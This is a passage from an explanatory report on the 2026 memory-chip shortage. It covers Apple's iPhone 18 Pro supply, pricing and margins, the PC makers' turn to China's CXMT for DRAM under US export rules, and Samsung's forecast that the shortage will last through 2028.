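On Apple's July earnings call, a week before Culpan's report, Tim Cook said the company had too few advanced-node processors after unexpectedly strong iPhone and Mac sales, which looks like the opposite problem.

MacRumors quoted Cook's remark about "very significant constraints currently, with limited flexibility in the supply chain" as an acknowledgment of pressure from the memory shortage. In the context of his full answer, Cook was referring mainly to processors, so the remark is poor evidence for Culpan's story.

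The two accounts can both be true, because they probably concern different chips. The A20 Pro was Apple's first N2 processor, so the iPhones and Macs that had sold so well used chips from older nodes. TSMC was short of 3-nanometer capacity at the time, and was building three more factories for that node and converting 5-nanometer equipment to it. Apple could have been short of processors for its current products while its A20 Pro chips waited for memory.

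By 10 August the memory shortage had already affected the Mac Studio, Mac mini and MacBook Air, according to MacTrast. Cult of Mac wrote that, according to Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, the shortage had led Apple to steer buyers from the MacBook Air to the more expensive MacBook Pro. The new iPhones were due in September, so Apple's July warning that supply would tighten by then is consistent with late memory as well as with scarce processors.

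### What later evidence can settle

Before the launch, TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 18 Preview* (2026) listed the 2-nanometer A20 Pro and new packaging among the reported features that Apple had not confirmed. Apple has since confirmed the process, according to tbreak. Engineers can open the phone and cut through its chips to see whether the memory sits beside the processor or on top of it. Such a teardown would settle the disagreement about WMCM, but it can't show how long a wafer spent in storage in July.

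The A20 Pro reached customers in phones, and on 6 November Apple also began selling an iPad mini with the chip, according to MacRumors. Apple evidently had enough finished chips by then to put them in a cheaper product, which suggests that any backlog was temporary.

Culpan and Kuo may have been describing the same delay. If Apple ordered wafers in the spring to match the memory it expected, and some of that memory came late, TSMC would have finished the wafers on time and held them for days or weeks, although neither company had planned a stockpile. People at the assemblers would have seen a scramble for DRAM, as Culpan's sources did, and someone who knew Apple's production plan could truthfully have told Kuo that it matched the expected supply. Such a delay could easily have tied up a few hundred million dollars' worth of processors. At the assumed wafer price, $1 billion would be about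 eight weeks of average A20 Pro production, and neither Culpan's sources nor TSMC's accounts point to a wait that long.

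## What did the shortage do to the iPhone 18 Pro and Apple's profits?

The memory shortage did not delay the iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple announced on 9 September 2026 and began selling on 18 September, at the usual time of year. Apple charged $100 more than for the previous model, but its profit margin fell because memory costs rose faster than prices. Apple (2026) still reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the three months to 26 September, its highest ever for that quarter.

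### Launch and availability

Customers could order the iPhone 18 Pro and the larger Pro Max from 12 September, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). The first countries included the United States, China, India, Japan and Germany, and another 20 countries followed on 25 September. The new phones came out at almost the same time of year as the iPhone 17 Pro, which went on sale on 19 September 2025.

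Before the launch, Culpan's sources worried that online orders would soon take longer and shops would run out. Apple's results suggest that any shortfall was modest. In July the company forecast mid-teens percentage growth in iPhone revenue, and the actual growth was 17.5%. But the quarter included only nine days of iPhone 18 Pro sales. A phone ordered in September and delivered in October counts toward the next quarter, so these results can't show how long people waited.

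Apple's earnings call of 2 November is better evidence, because by then the phones had been on sale for more than six weeks. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) reports that chief operating officer Sabih Khan said Apple still couldn't make enough products to meet demand. He named the Mac and iPad as the products likely to stay scarce throughout the holiday quarter. Supply was improving partly because the newest iPhones and Macs use TSMC's 2-nanometer node, which leaves more capacity on older nodes for other products.

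The foldable iPhone Duo was hard to get at first. Apple announced it in September but didn't start selling it until around 23 October. In the first days of sales, MacRumors headlines described long lines at Apple's stores and "very limited" store pickup, and one said demand had reportedly exceeded Apple's expectations. None of this shows that the memory shortage was the cause. According to Culpan, Apple planned for foldables to make up less than a tenth of this generation's phones, and a small first batch can sell out even when parts are plentiful.

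Apple's July forecast gives a rough idea of how much revenue it expected to lose to supply problems of all kinds. Revenue had grown by 16% in the June quarter, and Apple forecast 9% to 11% for the September quarter. Chief financial officer Kevan Parekh said that exchange rates would take about 2.5 percentage points off growth, and that exchange rates and supply constraints together explained nearly all of the slowdown, according to Snell's transcript. Using the middle of the forecast:

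16 − 10 − 2.5 = 3.5 percentage points

That is $3.6 billion on the previous year's revenue of $102.5 billion. Revenue actually rose by 11.7% (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*), so the loss may have been closer to $2 billion. The part due to memory was probably smaller still, since Cook had blamed the constraints mainly on processors.

### The $100 increase

The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 and the Pro Max at $1,299, both with 256 gigabytes of storage, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Starts at $1,199, Pro Max at $1,299* (2026). Each costs $100 more than the equivalent iPhone 17 model, an increase of 9% for the Pro and 8% for the Pro Max. Both phones now come with up to 2 terabytes of storage, which only the Pro Max offered before.

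Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had predicted the $100 increase, but many analysts had suggested larger ones over the summer. Counterpoint forecast that the most expensive Android phones would go up by $150 to $200, which shows how much a typical maker might have had to raise prices.

Apple also offered payment options that make the price increase less noticeable. In July it started Apple Upgrade, a leasing program for US customers run with the payments company Klarna. Leasing an iPhone 18 Pro costs from $34.99 a month for 24 months, or about $840 in total. Over two years, an extra $100 adds about $4 a month. Customers who bought the phone outright could get up to $1,200 off by trading in an iPhone 14 or newer.

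### Macs, iPads and the "hundred-year flood"

In June, Apple had raised prices on Macs and iPads already on the market. The MacBook Neo, its cheapest laptop, went up by 17% to $699, a steeper increase than the iPhone's. Apple also raised the prices of some home products in 2026.

On the July earnings call, Morgan Stanley analyst Eric Woodring called the price increases "kind of unprecedented" for Apple. Cook replied that the company had "reluctantly raised prices" because of a "hundred-year flood on the memory pricing with exponential increases". Oreskovic (2026) used the flood comparison in the headline of *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*.

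"Exponential" is a fair description of the first half of 2026, when LPDDR5X contract prices more than tripled. The increases had slowed by the time Cook spoke, but Apple's costs were still catching up because it had been using memory bought earlier at lower prices. Cook said on the same call that Apple paid more for memory in the March quarter than in the December quarter, and significantly more in the June quarter. He said it expected to pay more again in the September quarter.

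Woodring also asked whether Apple set its prices to protect its profit in dollars or its percentage margin, the two approaches in the $750 laptop example. Cook said that Apple followed neither as a formula, and that it looked at units, revenue and margin together over more than one quarter.

He thought it was too early to say how buyers had responded to the higher Mac and iPad prices, partly because shops still had older stock. The next quarter's results were inconclusive. Mac revenue rose 23.7% and iPad revenue fell 10.4%, but Apple attributed the iPad's decline to supply constraints and a strong quarter a year earlier, according to MacDailyNews (2026).

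### What the parts cost

TrendForce estimated that the parts for a 256-gigabyte iPhone 18 Pro would cost about 38% more than those for the iPhone 17 Pro, according to *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro Part Costs Explode 38% On Soaring Memory Prices* (Lilly, 2026). It expected the increase to exceed 40% in the first half of 2027. TrendForce attributed the increase mainly to memory prices and, to a lesser extent, to the 2-nanometer processor. It called higher retail prices "unavoidable".

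TrendForce's estimate appeared a month before Apple announced the phone, so it can't come from taking one apart. TrendForce tracks contract prices across the industry but doesn't know exactly what Apple pays, so its figure is best read as the cost of the phone at roughly the market price of memory.

An increase of 38% is plausible even if memory used to be a small part of the cost. Suppose that memory and storage made up 9% of the iPhone 17 Pro's parts cost and that their price rose fivefold, an increase of 400%:

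9% × 400% = 36%

Memory alone would then raise the total by 36%, and the new processor and everything else would add the other 2%. Memory's share of the parts cost would go from 9% to about a third. In earlier iPhones, the display and Apple's own chips accounted for most of the cost. The assumed price rise is close to the 5.3-fold increase in DRAM prices that TrendForce's forecasts imply for the year to the third quarter.

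How much of the increase Apple absorbed depends on what the iPhone 17 Pro's parts cost, which Apple doesn't publish. The table shows the result for three assumed parts costs. It counts the whole $100 as Apple's, although carriers and other shops keep some of it when they sell the phone.

| Assumed parts cost, iPhone 17 Pro | Added cost at 38% | Added cost left after the $100 increase |
|---|---|---|
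| $400 | $152 | $52 |
| $500 | $190 | $90 |
| $600 | $228 | $128 |

On these assumptions, customers paid for between 44% and 66% of the added cost, and Apple absorbed the rest. The extra $100 would have covered all of the added cost only if the parts had cost $263 or less, which is unlikely for a $1,099 phone.

Apple absorbed much more when measured against the price that would have kept its percentage margin. To keep parts at the same share of the price, the price would have had to rise by 38%, as the cost of the parts did, whatever they cost originally. The iPhone 18 Pro would then have started at about $1,517.

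### Gross margin from March to December

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays the direct costs of what it sells. For Apple, these include chips, screens and assembly, but not research or advertising. Refunds of US tariffs raised Apple's margin in two quarters of 2026 and offset part of the decline. Apple (2026) reported in July that the refunds had added about two percentage points to its June-quarter margin, which would otherwise have fallen.

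| Quarter ending | Reported gross margin | Effect of tariff refunds | Without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 49.3% | – | 49.3% |
| June 2026 | 50.1% | about 2 points | 48.1% |
| September 2026 | 47.9% | about 1 point | about 46.9% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 45–46% | none | 45–46% |

In January, Apple forecast a margin of 48% to 49% for the March quarter, according to MacRumors (2026). Apple did slightly better, so the first increases in memory costs had done little visible damage by then. The margin falls by 3.8 points from March to the midpoint of the December forecast, which is worth about $4.4 billion a quarter at the September quarter's revenue.

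The decline looks smaller when compared with the previous year. *Apple outpaces sales expectations* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Apple's gross margin was 47.2% in the September quarter of 2025. That is only 0.3 points higher than the margin a year later, excluding refunds.

In July, Parekh said that memory explained "more than 100%" of the 1.2-point fall in margin between the March and June quarters, and more than all of the 1.6-point fall Apple then expected for the September quarter. Memory alone would have lowered the margin further, but he said that older memory stock, cheaper parts of other kinds and a more profitable mix of products partly made up for it. Exchange rates had little effect. The September-quarter margin was about 0.4 points above the midpoint of Apple's forecast.

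Apple's services, such as the App Store and iCloud, also contributed to the decline. Their gross margin fell by 1.1 points between the March and June quarters, which Parekh attributed to a different mix of services. Since services bring in 28% of revenue, this lowered the company's margin by about 0.3 points. This doesn't contradict Parekh, but it means that savings elsewhere must have offset more than 0.3 points of the effect of higher memory costs.

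Memory was very probably the largest factor in the expected drop in margin for the holiday quarter, since John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive in September, told analysts to expect "even higher memory costs" in that quarter. Snell wrote that the drop was "all due to memory prices", which goes slightly too far, because Parekh said on the November call that Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, would also affect the margin in two ways. The cost of running it in data centers counts as a cost of services, and Apple will record part of the revenue from each device later, over the device's life. Apple gave no separate figures for these effects.

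These margins also allow a rough check of TrendForce's estimate. Suppose the iPhone 17 Pro's parts cost $500, with no other direct costs. A 38% increase in parts costs and a $100 higher price would lower the phone's gross margin by 12 points, from 54.5% to 42.5%. If the two Pro models brought in a third of Apple's holiday revenue, they alone would lower the company's margin by 4 points. Apple's forecast, which also covers Macs and iPads, is 3.8 points below its March margin and 1.7 points below its September 2025 margin. Apple therefore probably paid somewhat less than TrendForce's estimate implies, as one would expect given its stock of older memory, but the estimate doesn't look wildly wrong.

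### Record sales in a shortage

Apple's growth in the September quarter came from the iPhone, the Mac and services. The figures below are from MacDailyNews' notes on the November call.

| Product | Revenue, September quarter 2025 | Revenue, September quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $49.0 billion | $57.6 billion | +17.5% |
| Mac | $8.7 billion | $10.8 billion | +23.7% |
| iPad | $7.0 billion | $6.2 billion | −10.4% |
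| Wearables, home and accessories | $9.0 billion | $8.3 billion | −7.9% |
| Services | $28.8 billion | $31.6 billion | +9.8% |

Apple's iPhone revenue seems to have grown in the third quarter of 2026 mostly because revenue per phone rose. Omdia estimated that Apple shipped about as many phones as a year earlier, which would mean that revenue per iPhone rose by around 17%. The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026) credited early iPhone 18 Pro demand and higher prices with lifting the quarter's results. The $100 price increase can explain only a little of the rise in revenue per iPhone, because it is less than 10% of the price and applied only to new models, which were on sale for nine days of the quarter. A shift toward expensive models probably mattered more, because Apple launched only Pro models in September 2026, whereas a year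 earlier it had also launched the cheaper standard iPhone 17.

Selling the same number of phones was still a good result in a market that shrank by 20%. The Mac did better, and Ternus said Apple had never sold more Macs in a fiscal year. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Snell's correction that this was a record in units but not in revenue, so higher prices can't account for the Mac's success. The MacBook Neo was one of the main reasons for it, even at $699, and the Philippines ordered 170,000 for teachers and students.

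Apple's older memory stock helped it through the summer, but Cook said in July that this benefit would shrink after the September quarter.

Apple's size and cash also helped, though how much is unclear. It had $147 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. Cook said Apple had been "pulling supply ahead", meaning it got parts earlier than planned, but that there was a limit to this. The cheaper non-memory parts that Apple used to offset its memory bill may also reflect its bargaining power, or just weak demand from other phone makers.

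Apple increased its purchase obligations for manufacturing by $33 billion in the September quarter. These are orders it has committed to but not yet paid for, so its costs did not rise by $33 billion in three months. Snell called the increase "a lot of bill inflation", but obligations also grow when a company orders more parts or commits further ahead. Apple had good reason to accept higher prices, order more and commit further ahead before the holidays. A smaller company would find it much harder to promise suppliers that much money.

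Apple's high margins gave it the most room to absorb higher costs. In the June quarter it had a gross profit of about $54.8 billion and operating expenses of $19.1 billion. Its operating margin was about 33%, or 31% without the tariff refunds, compared with 6.9% at HP early in the year. If costs equal to 5% of revenue rose by half and neither company raised its prices, each would lose 2.5 points of margin, which is more than a third of HP's operating profit but only a twelfth of Apple's.

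Services provided about 42% of Apple's gross profit that quarter, which gave Apple some protection from the shortage because it doesn't have to buy a memory chip for each subscription it sells. But services revenue grew 9.8%, the slowest rate in three years, partly because of exchange rates, and Apple expected growth of 8% to 9% in the holiday quarter.

Apple's profit rose despite the shortage. Its gross profit in the September quarter was $54.8 billion, about $6.4 billion more than a year earlier, or about $5.3 billion more without the tariff refunds. Net profit was $30.7 billion. Earnings per share rose 14%, or about 11% without the refunds. Shrivastava (2026) wrote in *Apple postQ* in August that supply limits and memory costs clouded the company's outlook. Supply limits and memory costs did lower the share of each sale that Apple kept, but sales growth more than made up for it.

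## Why did HP, Asus and Acer turn to China's CXMT?

HP, Asus and Acer turned to CXMT in 2026 because they could not count on getting enough DRAM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. CXMT's memory was no cheaper than theirs. The three PC makers used very little of it, partly because they feared upsetting their main suppliers and partly because CXMT had little to spare.

### What *Nikkei Asia* reported

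On 5 February 2026 *Nikkei Asia* reported that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering Chinese memory for the first time. HP planned to watch the market until mid-2026. If DRAM was still scarce then, it might buy CXMT chips for products sold outside the United States, according to *Taiwan News*. Dell was testing CXMT's memory as a precaution and saw CXMT as a potential "lifesaver" for consumer electronics. Reuters reported in *The Star*, a Malaysian newspaper, that none of the four had immediately answered its request for comment.

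The August report suggests that HP followed its plan. Several large PC makers finished qualifying CXMT's DRAM around the middle of 2026 and began using it in a few notebook models, according to TechNode's *Sources say HP, Asus, and Acer begin adopting CXMT memory chips* (2026). TechRadar says none of these models is sold in the United States, while TechNode says only that they are sold "primarily" elsewhere. The list of companies using the chips does not include Dell.

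*Nikkei* relied on unnamed sources, and the articles retelling its report include no confirmation from HP, Asus, Acer or CXMT. They also give no volumes beyond the "small amounts" in the headline of *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory* (Warwick, 2026). TechRadar mentions "a few thousand budget laptops", but this looks like a figure of speech.

An executive at one PC maker told *Nikkei*, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment." The executive said buyers have to keep quiet about using CXMT because the three big memory makers hold more than 90% of the market. *HP·ASUS, 노트북에 창신메모리 쓴다…"반도체 너무 부족해* (김, 2026) reported that the executive also said sellers had the upper hand. A memory maker that decides each customer's allocation could give less to a customer that buys elsewhere, but no one has reported that Samsung, SK hynix or Micron threatened to do this.

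TechRadar concludes that fear of suppliers such as Samsung limits the PC makers more than US policy does. That may be true of how much CXMT memory they buy, but US policy better explains why they sell the laptops containing it outside the US, since Samsung would presumably object to losing sales in Germany as much as in Texas.

CXMT's limited supply also kept the volumes small. It gave most of its capacity to Chinese customers such as Huawei and would not take bookings beyond the current quarter, which made it hard to plan a laptop around its chips. A supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus told *Nikkei* that the companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source while the market was so tight. They bought small amounts mainly so that they could buy more later.

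### What qualification involves

DRAM makers follow shared standards, which set the connections, voltages and commands for each type of memory. A DDR5 module from CXMT therefore fits the same slot as one from Samsung. But two chips that meet the standard can still behave slightly differently at high speed or when hot, so a PC maker tests them in its own machines:

1. Engineers measure the electrical signals between processor and memory, to check that each 1 and 0 arrives clearly at full speed.
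2. They run the memory with each processor and version of the start-up software the laptop will use. This software adjusts the timing of the memory connection when the laptop starts.
3. They test it for long periods at high temperatures and look for errors, including after the laptop wakes from sleep.
4. They build a trial batch of laptops and check that the supplier's later deliveries match the samples.

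TechRadar says validating a new DRAM supplier takes months. HP had begun by February and several PC makers finished around mid-year, so about five months is a reasonable estimate. A company usually has to repeat part of the work for each new laptop design or memory chip.

A manufacturer can put Samsung memory chips in one batch of a model and CXMT chips in the next, and most buyers won't notice. Changing the processor supplier is much harder. Intel and AMD processors have different connections, so a manufacturer that switches needs a new motherboard, different start-up software and often new cooling. Switching to an Arm processor, such as Qualcomm's, also requires a different version of Windows, and some programs and drivers may not work.

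Many component makers also began validating their products for Chinese memory in July, according to PC Gamer's *Chinese RAM is reportedly landing in laptops from HP, Asus and Acer*. Each board or processor that passes makes testing a little easier for the next PC maker.

### CXMT's owners, money and products

CXMT began in 2016 in Hefei, a city in eastern China, with money from the city government. GigaDevice, a Chinese chip designer, also took part. The prospectus CXMT filed in December 2025 named no controlling shareholder. Its large investors included funds belonging to Hefei and Anhui province, as well as the national government's chip investment fund. Government investors gave CXMT time to grow while it lost money every year from 2022 to 2024.

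The shortage then transformed CXMT's finances. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, nearly five times the roughly 24 billion yuan it earned in all of 2024. By 31 July, four days after its Shanghai listing began, its market value had reached 3.54 trillion yuan ($523 billion), the highest of any Chinese company on an exchange chart, according to an article circulated by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). That is about seven and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors evidently expect the company to keep growing or prices to stay high.

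CXMT sells the main types of DRAM that phones and PCs use, including DDR5 and LPDDR5X. At the end of August, China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reported that CXMT had supplied LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, for a flagship phone that was one of the first to use it. China Daily is state-owned and attributes its praise to "industry experts", but the claim about the phone is easy to check because the phone is on sale. In September CXMT said it had begun mass production on a new DRAM platform, according to TechSpot's *China's CXMT just entered mass production of memory chips* (2026).

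A chip that works well in a phone can still be expensive to make. In early 2025, TechInsights took apart a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip from CXMT and found that the chip measured 67 square millimeters, or 0.239 gigabits per square millimeter. SemiAnalysis measured 0.296 for an older SK hynix DDR4 chip. CXMT used about 24% more silicon for the same amount of memory, although some of the gap comes from DDR5's more complex design. The new platform may have narrowed the gap.

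HBM is CXMT's clearest weakness. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. Huawei sells AI processors with its own brand of HBM but has not named the maker.

This weakness helps PC makers for now. Because CXMT doesn't make HBM in volume, it uses nearly all its wafers for the ordinary DRAM that its rivals have been cutting back.

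### How many wafers does CXMT process?

TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) relays an estimate from the research firm Citrini. The larger number can't be for a month. The world's DRAM factories process roughly two million wafers a month, so CXMT would have more than a third of the total, yet it has 9% of revenue and the same headline has it "closing in on Micron". Spread over a year, 720,000 wafers would be 60,000 a month, or 3% of the total, which is too low. The number makes most sense as a quarter's output:

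720,000 ÷ 3 = 240,000 wafers a month, or about 12% of the world's total

CXMT's memory capacity could nearly match Micron's in 2026, according to research reported in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* (Shilov, 2026). Micron still earned more than twice as much from DRAM as CXMT did in the third quarter. Micron gets more bits from each wafer and sells HBM and server memory.

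CXMT wants 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 and is planning its sixth large factory, according to Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*. That is a very ambitious target. If the industry's output grew by half by then, CXMT would have to make about five times as much as now:

30% × 1.5 ÷ 9% = 5

### How export controls limit it

Both of Shilov's articles name access to chipmaking machines, especially lithography machines, as the main obstacle. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on a wafer, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship one to China. CXMT depends on the previous type, immersion DUV, which shines deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The Netherlands requires export licenses for the better immersion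 DUV models.

The United States added its own controls in October 2022. American companies need a license to supply equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM, which the original rules defined as 18 nanometers or smaller. The rules also restrict Americans from helping to install and maintain equipment there. American machines for depositing and etching thin layers are hard to replace.

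A factory without EUV can still make small memory cells by splitting a fine pattern into two or more coarser ones and printing them one after another, with extra depositing and etching in between. When a layer needs two exposures instead of one, each lithography machine can process only half as many wafers through that layer. The extra steps also create more chances for a fault. The controls therefore make CXMT's chips more expensive and its factories slower to expand, but they have not stopped it from reaching 9% of the market.

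### Which US rules apply to its chips?

No US law stopped HP from putting CXMT memory in a laptop for an ordinary customer in 2026. The main rules restrict what the US government itself may buy.

| Rule | What it does | CXMT's position |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Section 1260H) | Names companies with links to China's military; imposes no immediate sanctions | Listed since January 2025 |
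| Section 805 of the 2024 defense act | Bars the Pentagon from contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and from buying their goods through others a year later | Applies |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | Bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese chips from 23 December 2027 | Named in the law |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Restricts exports of US goods and technology to a company | Not listed as of July 2026 |

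In February 2026 the Pentagon published an update to its 1260H list that appeared to remove CXMT and YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash, then withdrew the update without explanation. Both companies were on the 8 June version, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the list now has 188 companies. Some articles date CXMT's designation to June, but the June update only kept it on the list.

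Being on the list mostly hurts a company's reputation. In *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), Cleary Trade Watch expected the ban on direct Pentagon contracts to have little immediate effect because of the kinds of companies listed. The Pentagon is unlikely to buy memory chips directly from CXMT. Section 805 also exempts components, so it probably wouldn't cover an HP laptop with a CXMT chip. In a July filing, CXMT told investors that the designation "will not have a material adverse effect", according to Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026).

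Section 5949 matters more to a PC maker because it does cover chips inside other products. It names CXMT, YMTC and the contract chipmaker SMIC. From late 2027, a company that sells laptops to federal agencies will have to know which ones contain these companies' chips. Agencies can keep equipment they already own, and the law doesn't stop HP from selling laptops with CXMT chips to anyone else. But keeping the chips out of all American models is simpler than tracking them through warehouses and resellers. This may be one reason the first laptops with CXMT chips went to other countries.

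### The argument over Chinese memory

On 29 July a bipartisan group of US senators urged Apple to drop any plan to use Chinese memory. They warned that Apple would grow "dependent on critical supplies" from a company the government had designated a Chinese military company, according to the Office of Senator Schumer's *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC memory producers* (2026). A supplier in China could cut off deliveries during a conflict or trade dispute, and money from American customers could help it develop military technology.

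According to the *Wall Street Journal* article *Trump caught between Apple and Micron in fight over Chinese chips* (2026), Micron executives told US officials that letting CXMT sell to American technology companies anywhere in the world could destroy the US memory industry. They said Chinese competition had helped to do the same in steel. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told lawmakers that "we have to build capacity here".

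Another worry is that someone could tamper with the chips to steal data. A laptop's memory holds passwords and documents unencrypted while they are in use. But a DRAM chip has no network connection of its own, so a hidden function that picked out useful data would also need a way to send it. None of the reports about HP, Asus and Acer describes such a function in a CXMT chip. The risk is a stronger reason to keep the chips out of military systems than out of a student's laptop.

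Apple argues that Chinese memory would ease the shortage and might lower prices for Americans. It accuses Micron of price gouging, citing gross margins above 80%. It also says that Micron invests too little and will give most of its new capacity to AI customers. Micron answers that it plans to spend $250 billion in the United States. Memory executives also say that Apple and other customers squeezed suppliers in past downturns, leaving too little money for new factories. Both companies are arguing in their own financial interest, and the *Journal* describes long-standing hostility between them.

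Apple's claim about the shortage is weaker than it looks, because CXMT was already selling everything it made. If Apple bought some of those chips, Huawei or Xiaomi would have to find others, probably from Samsung or SK hynix. Apple would benefit, but the total supply of memory would stay the same. Apple's purchases would add to supply only if they helped CXMT build factories sooner, and a lack of chipmaking machines limits CXMT's expansion more than a lack of money does.

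For the same reason, a ban would do little harm to CXMT while memory is scarce, but it would matter in the next glut, when memory makers compete for customers again. If CXMT had already passed the tests at HP, Asus, Acer and Apple, it could then take orders from Micron by cutting prices. This gives Micron good reason to fight over small volumes now, and PC makers good reason to want a fourth supplier.

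### Apple's talks with CXMT

Apple had planned to use Chinese memory before. In 2022 it did the engineering work to use YMTC's storage chips, then dropped the plan after a political backlash.

In late June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Apple was seeking US approval to buy from CXMT. Apple wanted an assurance that the Commerce Department would not put CXMT on the Entity List, according to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026). It didn't need permission to buy the chips, but a later listing could have restricted the technical information it shared with CXMT, perhaps after it had designed a product around the memory. Bloomberg then reported that Apple was talking to both CXMT and YMTC but had no deal yet, according to *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (MacRumors, 2026). In July Tim Cook and other executives pitched the idea to President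 Trump and members of his cabinet, the *Journal* reported. They offered to use the chips only in products sold outside the United States.

Two reports from early August seem to conflict. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026), South Korea's *Digital Daily* reported that Apple had asked CXMT for a lower price on LPDDR5X and that CXMT had refused to charge less than the Korean makers. Huawei and Xiaomi had already reserved most of CXMT's output in long-term contracts at high prices. A few days later, the *Journal* reported that Apple was testing CXMT memory in iPhones and MacBooks and had held early talks about using it in some devices sold in China, according to China Economic Review's *Apple testing CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks* (2026).

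Both reports can be true, because engineers can test chips while negotiators argue over the price. "Collapse" is therefore too strong a word, and TechNode's *Apple’s Talks with China’s CXMT Hit a Price Hurdle* (2026) describes what happened better.

CXMT is more likely to have refused a discount because other customers were paying the full price than because its extra costs left no room for one, which was *Digital Daily*'s explanation. Micron's margin of 80% means that memory it sells for $100 costs at most $20 to make. If CXMT's costs were twice as high, it could charge $60 and still keep a third of the price.

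Politics made a deal even harder. The senators' letter gave Apple until 21 August to reply, according to an article circulated by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Apple did not immediately comment, according to another article from the office (2026). iClarified's *Commerce Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in mid-August that the administration opposed Apple's plan, though Apple might go ahead anyway. The politics "could prove insurmountable", according to Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026).

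On 24 August Micron's shares fell on a rumor that Trump would approve Apple's purchases of Chinese memory after China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited in September. The rumor came from a single social media post, according to Evans (2026) in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*. AppleInsider's *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026) called the leaker questionable and doubted the rumor. Two days later, Yang (2026) pointed out in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* that even with approval, Apple might not get the chips it wanted because CXMT's factories were full.

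On 8 September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring the idea. No US approval or purchase agreement had become public by early December.

### How many laptops could CXMT supply?

CXMT's whole output could supply most of the world's PCs, but the part it can spare for foreign companies is probably enough for only a few percent of them. About 970 chips of 67 square millimeters fit on a wafer. If 80% of them work, the wafer yields 776 chips of 16 gigabits each, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight:

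- 776 ÷ 8 = 97 laptops per wafer
- 240,000 wafers × 97 = 23 million laptops a month, or 70 million a quarter

At $26 per gigabyte, the September contract price of the common DDR4 chip, CXMT's $17.5 billion of revenue would equal 673 million gigabytes. That would be enough for 42 million laptops, fewer than the 70 million given by the other estimate. If CXMT made only laptop memory, it could therefore supply roughly 42 to 70 million laptops a quarter, compared with the 62.7 million machines PC makers shipped in the third quarter.

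CXMT also makes memory for phones and servers, and it supplies Chinese customers first. The share of its output left for foreign PC makers is unknown, so the table shows three possible shares.

| Share of output for foreign PC makers | 16-gigabyte laptops per quarter | Share of PCs shipped worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4–0.7 million | about 1% |
| 5% | 2.1–3.5 million | 3–6% |
| 10% | 4.2–7.0 million | 7–11% |

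Budget notebooks often have 8 gigabytes, so the same memory would supply twice as many laptops. The volumes reported in August are at or below the table's 1% row, since even 10,000 laptops need about 100 wafers. CXMT processes that many in around 20 minutes.

At 5%, CXMT could make a real difference to one company's range of cheap notebooks but not to the PC market, which shrank by about 16 million machines in the third quarter. New factories or weaker demand from Chinese phone makers could raise the share available to foreign buyers. By early December there was no public sign that HP, Asus or Acer had moved beyond small volumes.

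## Why did Samsung expect shortages until 2028, and what did it gain?

Samsung expected the shortage to last through 2028 because customers were already asking for more memory than it could make, and a new factory takes more than three years to produce its first wafers. Its chip division earned record profits from the shortage, 89.2 trillion won ($61.7 billion) in the second quarter of 2026 and 106.5 trillion won in the third. Samsung also used the shortage to sign five-year contracts with large customers, who paid partly in advance.

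### What Kim said on 30 July

Jaejune Kim, who represents Samsung's memory business on its earnings calls, told an analyst that "the supply shortage in 2027 is expected to worsen compared to this year" and that he expected it to continue in 2028, according to The News International's *Samsung sees chip shortage lasting until 2028* (2026). Samsung took questions in Korean, so the English wording varies. In Stock Alarm's transcript (2026), he expects the shortage to last "through 2028". Kim said it was hard to see beyond 2029.

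Kim thought supply was unlikely to increase significantly at any time through 2028. Some headlines, including *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 3 August 2026), shortened this to "until 2028", which can sound as if the shortage will be over when 2028 begins.

He first pointed to the spread of AI agents. Developers of the most advanced AI models couldn't rent enough computing power from the largest cloud companies, so they turned to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in AI. The neoclouds bought from server manufacturers, which then asked Samsung for more memory. Some model developers also asked Samsung directly for supply over several years.

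This chain makes double ordering possible. If a developer asks two cloud companies for the same computing power and also asks Samsung for memory, its needs may appear three times in the requests that Kim based his outlook on.

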